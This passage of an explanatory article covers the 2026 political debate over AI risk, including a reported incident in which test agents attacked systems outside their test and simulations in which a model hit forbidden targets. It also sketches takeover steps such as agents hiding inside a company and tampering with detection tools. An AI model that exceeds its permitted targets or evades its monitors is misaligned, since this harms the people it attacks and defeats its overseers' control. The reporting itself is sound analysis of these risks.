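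He also now wants a slower pace, an idea he rejected in 2023. He argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, so extra time would have been of little use. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, he says, and even another year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good reason to change his mind, though it is less reassuring to anyone who thinks the companies should never have built such models.

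### A warning shot or a security failure

People who saw the break-in as confirmation of their fears need not claim that the agents wanted power. Amodei argues that a more capable swarm with the same disregard for instructions could do catastrophic damage. The main question is whether developers will correct the behaviour as quickly as the models improve. In the British AI Security Institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked forbidden targets more often than earlier models had, which is a bad sign.

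Going from such an attack to a takeover would still take several steps. Agents would have to keep running unnoticed inside an AI company, interfere with the tools meant to detect them, and win over the company's newer models. The company would also have to hand those models more and more of its work. The July agents cooperated on long projects, but they weren't trying to stay hidden for years.

Others saw a failure of ordinary computer security. OpenAI had given capable models a hacking test, and the models hacked a system they could reach. On this view, the remedy is to isolate the test and monitor it closely, and talk of an AI takeover distracts from that. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, reports a related objection from Bill Gates to proposals for an emergency kill switch. Gates prefers mandatory monitoring because, he argues, AI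 systems cannot yet take over computers and make themselves impossible to shut down.

Gates is right that nobody has shown such an ability outside a test. But the security explanation is incomplete. Better isolation might have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, but poor isolation does not explain why hundreds of them joined an attack that was not part of the test. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers think security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The two readings also support some of the same measures, since people who fear a takeover want secure tests too.

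### A hoax, or a gift to China

Trump answered the warnings with six social media posts on 14 September. Anews' *I am the hoax buster* (2026) reports that he called an AI takeover a hoax "even wilder" than global warming or the investigations into his links with Russia. Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’* quotes another post, in which he claimed that the people warning about AI and data centres were the same ones who had warned about the climate, and told them not to kill "the Golden Goose".

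The comparison can persuade only people who already think climate change is a hoax. It is also an odd description of Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies depend on data centres. Trump implied that there is something to guard against both when he added that AI needs no guardrail except a strong and smart president and when he said his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

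Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, made a stronger case that didn't deny the danger. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports that he supports guardrails but wants companies to police their own safety, because he thinks a moratorium or hurried regulation would let China win the AI race. Even someone who fears a takeover could accept this argument if they expected China to be less careful.

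The argument depends on China continuing at full speed while America slows down, and on a modest delay being enough for America to lose its lead. Amodei thinks coordinated pacing could preserve the lead, though he admits it would be hard to verify whether authoritarian governments were complying. Supporters of a treaty can quote China's minister of state security, who wrote that month that AI endangered national security, but Johnson's side can quote his description of AI as "the main battleground for global technological competition".

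Altman replied that no amount of competitive pressure on America "should justify recklessness". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has called the risks overblown. He knows the industry well, but Nvidia would lose sales if the industry slowed down. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his financial interests should discount Huang's reassurance for the same reason.

### Why people who fear extinction keep building

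Cal Newport was more shocked by Hubinger's reply than by Coxon's resignation. The title of his piece, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, presents the reply as a threat. The objection is understandable, because a passenger can refuse to board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing, but nobody can opt out of a technology that might kill everyone. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, similarly concluded that society shouldn't let companies keep improving AI if their leaders admit to losing control of it.

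Amodei responds that stopping alone would leave the technology to others, including authoritarian states, while a careful company can push its rivals to compete on safety. This argument could be consistent with Hubinger's fear. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of AI killing everyone is 12% if a careful company quits and 10% if it stays. Its employees could then believe they were helping to build something with a 10% chance of killing everyone, and still think it would be worse for the company to quit.

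But the company also makes its rivals hurry. If that raised the chance to 14%, quitting would be the right choice. Nobody has measured either effect, and a company is badly placed to judge which is larger when one answer would put it out of business. Even if it calculated correctly, the complaint that nobody else agreed to take the risk would remain.

The charge that such warnings are marketing is weaker in Coxon's case. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before he would have received his company shares, so he no longer gains if Anthropic's value rises. This is good evidence that he is sincere, but it doesn't show that he is right, and it is weak evidence about the motives of those who stayed.

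Critics can object to company leaders without doubting their sincerity. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But he points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and is preparing to sell shares to the public while claiming a potential market of $30 trillion. A slower race could help whichever company is ahead. Karpf therefore asks who should set the pace, and wants Amodei to have less power over that decision.

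Amodei partly meets this objection, because he wants governments to require outside evaluators and society to have a say. Others doubt that Anthropic is sincere. When the company suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI earlier in 2026, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think the call was genuine, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that the investor David Sacks also questioned Amodei's motives in September. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed independent auditors but warned against letting a handful of companies control the technology.

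Some of the suspicions contradict one another. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Steve Bannon, his former strategist, accused the same companies of using the crisis to build "a moat, a cartel". A single rule is unlikely to both bankrupt a company and protect it from competitors, and which effect it has depends largely on its details. Expensive audits would hurt small competitors most, while a limit on training bigger models would hurt the leading companies most.

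### Sanders, Bannon and the White House accord

On 15 September Sanders and Bannon spoke back to back at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, which the Future of Life Institute organised. Nearly 300 people attended. The other speakers included Republican and Democratic members of Congress, a teachers' union leader and the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, as Scripps News' *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* reports.

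Sanders and Bannon agreed that AI was dangerous and that its owners had too much power, but their remedies conflicted. Sanders wanted Congress to ban superintelligence permanently and hoped that Trump and Xi Jinping would negotiate a pause. Bannon wanted Trump to act without waiting for Congress, cut off exchanges of chips and knowledge with China, and expel Chinese citizens from American laboratories. The pause Sanders hoped for would require cooperation from China, which Bannon wanted to isolate. Their alliance shows that alarm about AI crosses party lines, but they have not yet united behind any particular law.

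Two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump could present it as a response to public worry without slowing anyone down. At the assembly, Sanders had already rejected voluntary industry standards, comparing them to easing off the accelerator while driving toward a cliff.

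The bill that Sanders introduced with Representative Greg Casar is far stricter. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* (Landes, 2026) describes prison sentences of up to 20 years and a pause on systems trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations until a federal review process is working. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ calculations a second would reach that limit in about 12 days, so the pause would apply to models well short of superintelligence. Only the permanent part of the bill would ban superintelligence itself.

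### After the midterms

Democratic control of Congress gives the bill a better chance of getting a hearing, but not necessarily of becoming law. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) lists investigations, spending negotiations and legislation among the party's new powers. Democratic congressman Ted Lieu promised public hearings and votes on "reasonable" guardrails, according to Gândul's *Democrații iau în considerare să limiteze dezvoltarea accelerată a superinteligenței*. But Trump has threatened to veto Democratic bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so any law he opposes would need many Republican votes.

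More modest proposals already have some bipartisan support. Giella describes a bill by Lieu and a Republican colleague that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down, and would let federal officials step in when a system is causing harm. Another bipartisan bill would set standards for identifying and monitoring AI agents. Agreement between individual members has not been enough so far. In September the Senate blocked a bill by John Kennedy, a Republican, for an emergency shutdown mechanism.

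Trump did not soften his position after the defeat. On 6 November he wrote that he was completely behind "super intelligence", according to Lidovky.cz's *Budu spolupracovat se státy, které chtějí zbohatnout díky AI, napsal Trump*. He uses the term for AI in general and wants the government to do the same, while Sanders's ban concerns systems that outperform people at everything. A voter could therefore agree with both men, even though their positions sound directly opposed, and a poll question about "super intelligence" would now be harder to interpret.

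The midterm campaign also shifted attention away from extinction, as groups favouring regulation turned that fear into messages about jobs, children's safety and data centres. These groups spent $44.4 million, against $27.9 million from the industry's supporters, according to the Israeli news site Ynet, which drew on reporting by *Politico*. Anthropic gave about $40 million to organisations linked to one pro-regulation network, which gives critics another reason to ask whose interests the company's warnings serve. The movement's best-known candidate in New York lost his primary even though his side spent more.

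Some politicians on the left now talk mainly about harms they say AI has already caused. Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, blamed outdated information from AI for the American bombing of a girls' school in Iran and contrasted the bombing with a "hypothetical future". Sanders, who had compared superintelligence to nuclear weapons in September, campaigned after the election for housing and hospitals instead of data centres.

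In mid-November, outages at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN revived fears of a larger disaster. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said investigators had found no cyberattack or coordinated operation by another country, and Vice President JD Vance said the government did not expect a crisis. Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official, warned that mostly harmless failures could one day become much worse. The outages show how much depends on a few computer systems, but by the government's account they are not evidence that AI agents, or people using them, had begun attacking those systems.
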